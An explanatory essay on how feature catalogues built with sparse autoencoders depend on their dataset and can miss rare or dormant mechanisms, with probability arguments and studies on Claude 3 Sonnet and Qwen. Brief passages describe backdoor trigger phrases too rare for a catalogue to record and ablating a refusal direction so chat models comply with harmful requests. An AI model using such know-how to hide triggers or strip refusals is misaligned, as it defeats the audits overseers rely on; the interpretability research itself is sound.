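# How feature catalogues of neural networks depend on the dataset, and the mechanisms they can miss

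## How a feature catalogue is made, and where the dataset enters

A feature catalogue lists and describes the features inside a neural network. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. In a language model, it might be a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, a sarcastic tone, or an error in code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs, build these catalogues by running a network on a large collection of inputs, recording its internal activity, and splitting the recordings into recurring parts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial language models. Their largest catalogue had room for about 34 million entries.

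The choice of inputs matters because everything in the catalogue comes from recordings made on those inputs. A network's weights, the numbers set during training, determine its output on every possible input, but any dataset covers only a tiny share of those. Part of the computation may play no role on the chosen inputs, and so be missing from the catalogue, but still control the output on other inputs. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much it matters. Below, "analysis data" means all the inputs that researchers use to find, describe or test the features in a catalogue. A "mechanism" is a part of the network's computation that does a particular job on some inputs.

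### Activations, directions and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called its activations. A language model does this for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Most catalogues are based on the hypothesis that features correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is the sum $s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + \ldots$, where $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ are the directions of the features present and $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ are their strengths, so finding the features means finding their directions.

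In language models, a feature's direction seems rarely to match a single neuron, that is, one coordinate of the vector, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Superposition causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others. If features are sparse, meaning seldom active, they are rarely active together and so interfere little.

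Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

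Because of superposition, a researcher can't read the features off the neurons and doesn't know in advance how many directions to look for. Elhage and colleagues discuss sparse coding as one remedy. The researcher stacks the activations on $d$ inputs into a matrix $H$, one row per input, so $H$ depends on which inputs were chosen. Sparse coding then approximates $H$ as a product $AB$, where the rows of $B$ are feature directions and $A$, which is mostly zeros, holds the strength of each feature on each input.

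### The sparse autoencoder

For networks of realistic size, researchers usually approximate this factorisation with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. The units are called latents here, and each latent is a candidate feature. (Templeton and colleagues simply call them features.) The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into the strengths of the latents:

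$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either silent or positive. The decoder then adds up one direction per latent, each in proportion to its strength:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

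Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\big[R(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\,S(\mathbf{x})\big], \qquad R(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\rVert^2, \qquad S(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i n_i\,f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $n_i$ is the length of the decoder direction that belongs to latent $i$.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in the latents, so that only a few are active on any token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction because training could otherwise make the strengths tiny and the directions long, which would reduce the penalty to almost nothing without changing the reconstruction.

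Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the catalogue missed up to 35% of the variance in those activations.

The dataset enters through $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$, the average over activations that the network produced on it. A feature counts toward this average in proportion to its frequency in the dataset, as Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) make explicit in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, so a feature that never occurs there contributes nothing.

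### Three points where data enter

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from many institutions, divides reverse engineering a network into three steps, which are decomposing the network, describing its parts, and validating the descriptions. Each step uses a dataset.

In the decomposition step, the dataset supplies the activations on which the SAE trains. Sharkey and colleagues write that the latents depend on this dataset, call the dependence undesirable, and warn that the training distribution may be too narrow. They also object that dictionary learning, the family of methods to which SAEs belong, decomposes a network's activations but not its mechanisms. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that a catalogue is meant to list the features a network uses, and that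 these presumably stay the same whatever data is used to study it. If the catalogue changes with the data, at least some of what it contains or omits is due to the data.

A trained SAE gives directions without descriptions, so the second use of data is to describe the latents. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each latent with passages from the 20 texts in their SAE dataset that activate it most. For one latent, all the passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and that becomes its description. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe the usual automatic procedure, which records each latent's activations across a large dataset, selects the examples with the highest values and some with lower ones, and has a language model write a description that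 fits them. The description can only be as general as the examples. Sharkey and colleagues caution that the top examples can give a false impression of what a latent represents, and that this impression can vary with the dataset.

The dataset enters a third time when the descriptions are tested. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate passages that activated a latent on a scale from 0, where the description was irrelevant to the passage, to 3, where the latent cleanly identified the text. The ratings measure whether the concept is present when the latent is active on text from the dataset, but not what else would activate the latent.

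Gur-Arieh and colleagues test descriptions on new inputs. A language model reads the description and writes some sentences that should activate the latent and some that should not. The description passes if the average activation is higher on the first set. This test is better in one respect, since the sentences need not resemble the original examples. But because the sentences are based on the description, neither set is likely to contain anything the latent responds to that the description leaves out, so the test will probably miss the omission.

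*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores are also similar for trained and random transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A good score therefore can't, by itself, show that a latent reflects anything the network learned.

Despite these drawbacks, researchers work from data partly because activations have far fewer dimensions than weights, as Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledge. Data are also needed to work out what features mean. A reader who replied to Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that a researcher may know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. Data connect a direction in activation space to something in the world, and without that connection a catalogue would be a list of unlabelled vectors.

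### The hope of a complete catalogue

Safety was one of the main reasons for wanting a catalogue. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They found it promising to "identify and enumerate over all features", which they compare to a universal quantifier, the "for all" of formal logic. With a complete list, a researcher could make statements about everything in the network, including dangers nobody had thought to test for. The paper calls this idea "enumerative safety" in its notes on author contributions.

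They had in mind the claim that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that together do some job. They still expected the list to include features for deception, because a model that represents the world will also represent its unpleasant parts. Templeton and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they report features related to lying and warn readers not to confuse knowing about lies with being able to lie, or with actually lying.

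A statement of that kind fails if the list lacks one deception feature or one relevant connection. The training loss of an SAE can only reward having every direction needed to reconstruct the activations from the dataset, whereas the safety statement covers whatever the network might do after its release, including on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Elhage and colleagues write that useful safety claims need accounts that hold both across the full distribution and off distribution, so they consider it insufficient to understand a network on a narrow slice of its inputs. For the safety statement to hold, "all features" would have to mean every feature that the weights can produce on any input the network may receive.

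Nobody has an independent count of a network's features to check a catalogue against. Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. This definition refers to hypothetical larger networks and doesn't give the number of features in the network being studied. Templeton and colleagues describe their own set of features as incomplete.

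### A layer with two mechanisms

The gap between complete for the data and complete for the network already appears in a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Let the layer multiply its input by

$$W = u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top, \qquad v_1 = u_1 = (1,0), \quad v_2 = u_2 = (0,1).$$

Each term is a mechanism that reads from the input along $v$ and writes to the output along $u$. The first mechanism copies the first coordinate to the output and the second mechanism copies the second coordinate, so $W$ is the identity matrix.

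Now suppose every input in the analysis data has the form $(a,0)$, with $a$ positive. On these inputs the second mechanism computes $v_2^\top x = 0$ and adds nothing, so the output is $(a,0)$. An SAE trained on these activations needs only one latent, with direction $(1,0)$. The encoder weights for the second coordinate are always multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the loss and get no gradient from it. Adding more inputs of the same form or using a larger SAE won't change this. The description of the one latent will be correct and will pass its tests, but on the input $(0,1)$ the second mechanism produces the whole output.

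The same argument applies if the second term is $c\,v_2^\top$, where $c$ is any vector. All such layers have the same activations on the analysis data, so a procedure that uses only those activations must return the same catalogue for all of them, even though their outputs on $(0,1)$ differ, since each layer outputs its own $c$ there.

The example is too easy in one way, because anyone who looked at the recordings would notice that the second coordinate is always zero and wonder what it is for. In a large network with superposition, the missing feature's direction would overlap with directions in regular use, so there might be no coordinate that is always zero.

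### The argument, and four kinds of gap

The case against treating a catalogue as complete has three premises.

1. A catalogue contains only what shaped the network's activations on the analysis data.
2. A network can contain mechanisms that leave little or no trace in those activations.
3. Such mechanisms can matter on other inputs.

So a catalogue that is complete for its data may be incomplete for the network.

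The two-mechanism layer shows that the premises can all be true together, but it isn't evidence that they are true of real language models. The first premise is close to a description of the method, although a latent found using one set of inputs may well be active, and mean the same thing, on others. Chughtai and Bushnaq make a claim close to the second premise when they write that some of the structure of a model's computations is not manifest in its individual activation spaces. One reply was that a layer's activations contain all the information the model needs to make its prediction. That is compatible with the second premise because it concerns only the prediction on the current input, just as $(a,0)$ in the example contains everything the network needs to handle that input.

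The conclusion is only that a catalogue may miss mechanisms, so someone can accept it and still trust a good catalogue. The missing part could be small and unimportant if the analysis data are about as varied as the inputs the network will receive, or if networks handle unfamiliar inputs by recombining features they also use on familiar ones. People mostly disagree about how much a catalogue misses.

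A catalogue can fall short in four ways that call for different remedies. Small changes to the example produce each kind of shortfall.

In the simplest case, the feature is absent from the data, as when every input has the form $(a,0)$. A broader dataset in which the second coordinate varies would solve this problem.

A catalogue can also miss a feature that is present in the dataset but too rare. Suppose that one input in ten million is $(0,1)$. The recordings now contain the feature, but a latent for it would lower the average loss so little that training may use the latent for something else.

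A catalogue can also include a feature but describe it wrongly. Suppose the first coordinate measures mentions of a bank, the second measures urgency of tone, and the two are equal in every text in the dataset, so all inputs have the form $(a,a)$. One latent along $(1,1)$ then reconstructs every input, and its description will be something like "urgent messages about banks". The catalogue therefore shows two mechanisms as one, although both were active throughout. For a calm text about a bank, $(1,0)$, the closest this latent can come is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

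Finally, dormant mechanisms are present in the weights but have no effect on any input in the analysis data. In the original example, the second mechanism is dormant because its feature is absent. A mechanism with a threshold can be dormant even when its feature is present. Suppose the second term is instead $u_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_2^\top x - 1)$, and the second coordinate varies between 0 and ½. The feature is now common in the data, and an SAE on the layer's inputs may well list it and describe it correctly. But the mechanism always outputs zero on this data, and nothing in the catalogue indicates what happens when the second coordinate exceeds 1. More data from the same range would not activate the mechanism. To discover it, a researcher would have to find an input that crosses the threshold or look at the weights.

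## Mechanisms too rare to be recorded

A rare feature enters a catalogue only if the dataset contains at least one token on which it is active and the SAE learns a latent for it. Both conditions depend heavily on the feature's activation frequency, the share of tokens on which it is active. Elementary probability gives the chance that a feature never appears in the data. If it does appear, whether it gets a latent depends on how much it adds to the training loss compared with other features.

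### The chance of never seeing a feature

Suppose a feature has activation frequency $p$ and researchers record $N$ tokens, each an independent draw from the same distribution. The feature is silent on any one token with probability $1-p$, so it is silent on all of them with probability

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

The product $pN$ is the expected number of sightings. For $N$ = 400 million and a feature active once per billion tokens, $pN$ is 0.4 and the chance of no sighting is about 67%. For a feature active once per 100 million tokens, the chance drops to about 2%. The chance of missing a feature also falls quickly with more data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Google trained those SAEs on 8 billion tokens. In a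 sample of that size, the chance of missing the once-per-billion feature would be only about 0.03%.

The same formula gives a bound on $p$ when a feature has not appeared. Setting $e^{-pN}$ to 5% gives $pN = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so after $N$ tokens without an activation, researchers can be 95% confident that $p$ is below $3/N$, a result known as the rule of three. For 400 million tokens the bound is 7.5 activations per billion tokens, so the feature could still activate up to about 7,500 times in a trillion tokens.

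Drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, explains that a drug may still cause a side effect that didn't appear in a trial, but warns that the rule can overstate the frequency of unobserved effects. For features too, $3/N$ is an upper limit, and the true frequency may be zero.

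The rule also assumes that researchers would recognise the feature if it appeared. They can search a dataset for a particular name and find no occurrences, but they can't search for a feature nobody has thought of, so the rule can only rule out features they already suspect.

### Many rare features together

A network may have many rare features, and their combined frequency can be substantial even if each one hardly matters. If a network had a million features, each active on average once per billion tokens, about 670,000 of them would never appear in a sample of 400 million tokens. Together these would produce about 0.00067 activations per token, so roughly one new token in 1,500 would activate a feature that the sample didn't contain.

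Statisticians call the total probability of everything absent from a sample the missing mass. The usual way to estimate it, which Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces to cryptographic work by Good and Turing during the Second World War, is to count the items that occur exactly once:

$$\widehat{M} = \frac{\text{number of items seen exactly once}}{N}.$$

In the example, about 268,000 features would appear exactly once, and dividing by 400 million gives 0.00067 again. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why this works. An observation whose item occurs nowhere else in the sample would have been a discovery for someone who had only the rest of the sample. The share of such observations therefore approximates the chance that the next observation will be a discovery.

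The estimate can be made without knowing how many unseen items there are, but it requires a count of the items seen once. An SAE won't provide this count, because a feature that occurs once in the training data has almost no chance of getting a latent. Researchers can count words or names in the text instead, but that estimates how much vocabulary is missing, which is at best a proxy for missing features.

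### When the assumptions fail

Tokens in a text are not independent draws, since a document that mentions an obscure chemist once will probably mention her again. Suppose a feature is active once per billion tokens on average, but its activations come in bursts of 20, each within one document. The bursts occur once per 20 billion tokens on average, so the chance that a sample of 400 million tokens contains no activations is 98%, compared with 67% if the activations were independent. For such features, applying the rule of three to the number of documents rather than tokens would be safer.

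Bursts distort the Good–Turing estimate more, because an item that always comes in bursts rarely appears exactly once. Pananjady and colleagues give the example of a sequence that usually repeats its last item and, with a small probability $r$, draws a new one at random from a set much larger than the sample. If $r$ is at most ¼, the true missing mass is at least ¾ on average, but the estimate averages no more than $r$. A longer sequence doesn't fix this if the set of items remains much larger than the sequence. To correct for bursts, they remove an observation together with a window of its neighbours before checking whether the same item occurs elsewhere. In their tests, which included natural text, this could be much more accurate than the original estimator. For features tied to the topic of a document, the window would have to cover at least the whole document.

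The other assumption is that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as the analysis data. This fails whenever new kinds of users start using the model, and it fails completely for deliberate triggers. If someone has trained a model to misbehave on a secret phrase, the phrase may never occur in ordinary text, but anyone who knows it can type it at will. The bound of 7.5 per billion would still be correct for ordinary text but useless against the attack. Forecasts that use more common outputs to predict rare ones also depend on this assumption.

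Researchers can also exploit this dependence on the dataset by choosing data in which a suspected feature is common, as in an experiment on refusals described in the next section.

### Competition for latents

A feature that does occur in the data still has to be worth a latent. Take a feature of strength $s$ whose direction doesn't overlap with any others. Without a latent, it adds $s^2$ to the reconstruction error on every token where it is active. With a latent of strength $f$, the cost on those tokens is $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

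$$p\left(s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2,$$

as long as $s$ is larger than $\lambda/2$.

If two equally strong features are active on 1 in 1,000 tokens and 1 in 10 million tokens, the first weighs 10,000 times more in the loss. The rare feature would have to be about 100 times stronger to make up for this, because the loss squares the error. When there are fewer latents than features, the loss is lowest if the features left out are those that would reduce it least. Michaud and colleagues show that when all features are equally strong and either present or absent, the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most frequent features and none to the rest.

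Rare features are also learned more slowly, because the gradient for a latent's direction is an average over tokens, and tokens without the feature contribute nothing to it. To correct this, Vafaii and colleagues replace the encoder with an iterative search for the active latents and rescale each update by the Fisher information, which measures how much a change in the parameters alters the probability distribution they describe. They prove that this rescaling gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. On synthetic data with known features, their method detected rare ones with few misses or false alarms. On Gemma 2 activations, after training on about 6 million tokens, it matched the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on 8 billion, in a test of how well single latents detect concepts.

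This method makes much better use of each occurrence of a feature, but the feature has to occur in the data at least once. A sample of six million tokens has a 55% chance of missing a feature that is active once per 10 million tokens. The method's objective is still an average over inputs, so if latents are scarce, omitting a rare feature worsens the objective least.

### The concept-frequency test

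In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether the catalogues for Claude 3 Sonnet left out rare concepts. They gave the model a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Sonnet describe what each one responds to. A human rater then judged whether any description was specific to that concept.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs when they searched their largest SAE. The catalogue evidently lacked separate entries for some of the network's knowledge.

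They then ran the test on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and counted how often each name occurred in a stand-in for the SAE's training data. Elements that appeared often in this text almost always had a latent, and those that appeared rarely or not at all did not. Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts.

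The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was similar in all four categories. In each SAE, this threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). The SAE with 34 million latents had about 12 million alive ones, so its threshold was slightly below one mention in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided.

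Templeton and colleagues conclude that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion alive latents, some 80 times as many as their largest SAE had. The number of alive latents also grew more slowly than the total. Their largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but, going by the shares of dead latents they report, only about 11 times as many alive ones. If an SAE must encounter each feature a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data would also have to grow in proportion to the feature's rarity.

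The SAE may have failed to pick up a feature that Sonnet had, or Sonnet may have had only a weak feature or none. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the SAE data closely resembled Sonnet's training data, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other.

Information that lacks its own latent may still be represented by a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state would together identify New York City. This is a good reason not to read the 60% figure as a measure of lost information. But someone searching the catalogue for signs of danger could easily overlook a combination of harmless-looking entries.

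### Later evidence

Later work has assumed that a small SAE learns only the part of the feature list it has room for. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark built from synthetic activations, where the true features are known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs with 4,096 latents on it, assumes that they learn roughly the first 4,096 of the 16,384 features, and classes the remaining 12,288 as outside the SAE.

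Even an SAE with enough latents for every feature may miss most of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a synthetic test with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and SAEs with 3,200 latents. Three common kinds of SAE accounted for 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth kind, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings. An SAE can therefore achieve a reconstruction about as good as the one for Claude 3 Sonnet and still miss nearly every feature.

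Some evidence also comes from images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents with human labels of bird photographs. For the rare label "purple underparts", none of the four images retrieved showed a bird with purple underparts. This is a single failure case, but the paper presents it as a sign that matching depends on how often a concept appears in the data.

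### When common features take more than one latent

The 2024 result suggests that a larger SAE will steadily learn rarer features. Michaud and colleagues describe how this could fail if some features are curved surfaces, or manifolds, rather than single directions. An angle is a simple example, since its values form a circle. A few latents can roughly reconstruct a circle, and more latents can divide it into smaller arcs, each active on fewer inputs. When the researchers trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling until dozens of latents were used on it. Latents used this way are not available for rarer features.

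In their model, feature $i$ in order of frequency has $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and $n_i$ latents reduce the loss on that feature to $n_i^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means that frequencies fall off steeply, and a small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. The task is to minimise $\sum_i p_i n_i^{-\beta}$ with a fixed total of $N$ latents. At the best allocation, one more latent is worth the same on every feature, which gives

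$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, most of the new latents go to the most frequent features, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find about 4.5 times as many features. In one of the paper's simulations, a single common manifold caused an SAE with 100 million latents to find only 3 million features.

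Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this situation, because they know neither the true feature frequencies nor the shapes of the manifolds in real networks. The strongest argument they see against it comes from experiments on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05. When they let the distance vary, as it would if a feature can be active to different degrees, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension. They consider varying distances more realistic. They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope SAEs. Tiling should produce many latents with almost the same direction, but they found only a few, and the nearest neighbours of these were dead in the SAE they examined.

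Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. They take it to be between about 0.5 and 0.7 because the activation frequencies of Gemma Scope latents fall off with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which would be even more favorable to SAEs. They also acknowledge that latent frequencies are an uncertain guide to feature frequencies.

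### Whether the network learns rare things at all

A catalogue can't miss a mechanism that the network never learned. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) find that networks, like SAEs, favour what is common, and for a similar reason. In a simple setting with many regression tasks, they prove that the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, where a feature's utility is the frequency of its task times the feature's strength within that task. Narrow networks are therefore less likely to learn rare tasks and tasks that spread over many weak features.

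Huang and colleagues also show how a network's size affects whether it learns a rare task during training. A small network learns something from each batch that contains the rare task, but updates from common tasks overwrite it before the next such batch arrives, so the network keeps starting again. A large network has enough capacity to learn the common tasks well, so their updates become weak, and what it has learned of the rare task survives and accumulates. To isolate this effect, the researchers withheld the rare task for long stretches and then supplied all the missed examples at once, which kept its overall frequency the same. Longer gaps hurt narrow networks much more than wide ones.

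They repeated the test with language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two invented tasks, comparison and modular addition, written with random tokens so that ordinary text was unlikely to contain them. The frequencies of these examples ranged from 7.8 in 1,000 down to 2.4 in 100 million. The larger models did much better than the smaller ones on the rarer tasks, including on examples they had not seen in training.

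Some features that are too rare for a catalogue may therefore be too rare for the network as well, particularly if the network is small. Larger networks retain rarer things, so their catalogues need to be larger too. Huang and colleagues compared model sizes on the comparison task at a frequency of 2.4 per million. If the threshold that Templeton and colleagues found applied here, an SAE would need around 400,000 alive latents for an even chance of listing a feature that rare. This estimate is rough because the threshold comes from named concepts in one model. Huang and colleagues also didn't test language models above 4 billion parameters, and they caution that extremely rare tasks might behave differently.

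Their result also concerns learning from a fixed mixture of data. They note that further training after the main run can teach a small model tasks it failed to learn from the mixture. A few thousand examples of a trigger phrase during this training would make the phrase common for long enough for the model to learn it. The phrase could still be too rare to appear even once in the web text that researchers later use to build a catalogue.

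## How the choice of dataset changes the catalogue

Whether a feature is rare depends on the data. Requests for help with a crime are unusual in web text but less so in chatbot logs, so a catalogue built from web text may miss a feature that responds to them, while one built from chatbot logs may include it.

In 2024, four researchers tested this by training two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a chat model with about half a billion parameters, and changing only the text. One SAE used activations on the Pile, a large mix of web pages, academic papers, books, code and other text (called "web text" below). The other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers also put the Pile text into the model's chat format, so the format can't explain the results.

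They then tested each SAE on both kinds of text. In the table, "loss recovered" is 100% if the model predicts text as well from the SAE's reconstructions as from its own activations, and 0% if it predicts no better than with the activations set to zero.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | Active latents per token | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 96.2% | 81.2% |
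| Web text | Chats | 75 | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Chats | Web text | 71 | 93.7% | 74.2% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 97.1% | 80.8% |

Each SAE did modestly better on the kind of text it was trained on. Someone who saw only these figures might well use the web-text SAE to study a chatbot.

### The refusal direction

Refusals allowed a sharper test, because the researchers knew in advance what a good catalogue should contain. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in the activations of chat models, and removing it makes the models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. To compute it, the researchers took 64 pairs of instructions, each with a harmful instruction $h_j$ and a harmless one $b_j$, and recorded the activation $x$ at the last position. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

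$$r = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{j=1}^{64} x(h_j) - \frac{1}{64}\sum_{j=1}^{64} x(b_j).$$

Replacing each activation with its reconstruction gives the SAE's version of this direction. The decoder's constant term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

$$\hat r = \sum_i \left(\bar f_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i,$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the average strength of latent $i$ on each set of instructions and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The coefficient in brackets measures how much each latent contributes to the refusal direction.

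The chat SAE's $\hat r$ was much closer to the true direction $r$. The researchers then kept only the $k$ latents with the largest coefficients and fitted new weights to approximate $r$ as closely as possible. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to approximate $r$ better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

In the chat SAE, the two latents that contributed most fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third fired at the end of harmless ones. In the web-text SAE, the top latent often fired at the end of the assistant's answers, and the second fired on newlines, often in text related to chemistry. The web-text latent best aligned with refusals fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occurred. It seems to represent references to harm in general, which are common in the Pile. Harmful instructions are rare there, so the SAE is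 less likely to learn a latent for them.

The researchers also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. They took the best latent from each SAE and removed its direction at every layer and token while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction suppressed refusals more than removing the web-text latent's, and slightly more than removing $r$ itself.

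Two further SAEs, trained on activations from the base model (the version before chat training), separated the effect of the text from that of the model. The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text. For this task, the text mattered more than which of the two models had produced the activations. (The next section discusses transfer between base and chat models more generally.)

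These results come from one small model and one type of SAE, with a single training run for each combination of model and dataset. The researchers didn't test whether a much larger SAE trained on web text would find the refusal latent. Although the web-text SAE lacked that latent, a combination of its other latents could partly represent the refusal direction, as in Templeton and colleagues' example of New York City.

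### How much is due to chance

With one run per dataset, some of the difference could come from the random weights with which an SAE starts training. A number called the seed determines these weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed the seed and kept everything else the same, including the order of the data. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, using an algorithm that maximises the total similarity of the pairs. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (The cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

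Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The latents that fired least often were the least likely to recur. Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a single run probably misses features that another run would find.

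This makes it harder to attribute a difference between two catalogues to the data, but chance probably doesn't explain the refusal result. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs, the kind used in the refusal experiment, agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each token. The refusal result also held for more than one SAE: the base-model SAE trained on chats beat the web-text SAE, and so did another trained only on the users' side of the conversations, with a quarter as many tokens.

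*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post that covers only GPT-2 small, reports that changing the dataset made a much larger difference than changing the seed. With 12,288 latents, SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds had about 55% of their latents in common. When the datasets differed instead, the overlap ranged from 6% to 29%. It was highest for the Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections, and lowest for RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of synthetic stories. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose because the post lets several latents share a partner, which inflates the overlap.

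### Adding data on a chosen topic

If the catalogue lacks detail on a topic, researchers can add text about it to the SAE's training data. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, as described in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They wanted features specific to biological weapons but found few, even in the SAE with 34 million latents. The closest ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After they added synthetic text about biological weapons, the most useful latent for predicting harmful biology prompts responded specifically to passages about modifying pathogens. The note gives no numbers, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Later work at Anthropic reportedly found that classifiers for such prompts performed better with SAEs trained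 this way.

Templeton and colleagues' results suggest why adding text on a topic to the training data can work so well. Their largest SAE had an even chance of having a feature for a concept mentioned about once in 12 million tokens. If researchers make a topic 1% of the training data, a concept mentioned once in every 120,000 tokens of text on that topic reaches the same overall frequency. The other features become only 1% rarer, but fifty such topics would take up half the data.

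*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs that give up on listing everything and look for rare features in one subdomain. It also changes the loss. An ordinary SAE minimises the average loss over tokens, whereas tilted empirical risk minimisation minimises

$$\frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[e^{\,t\,\ell(\mathbf{x})}\right],$$

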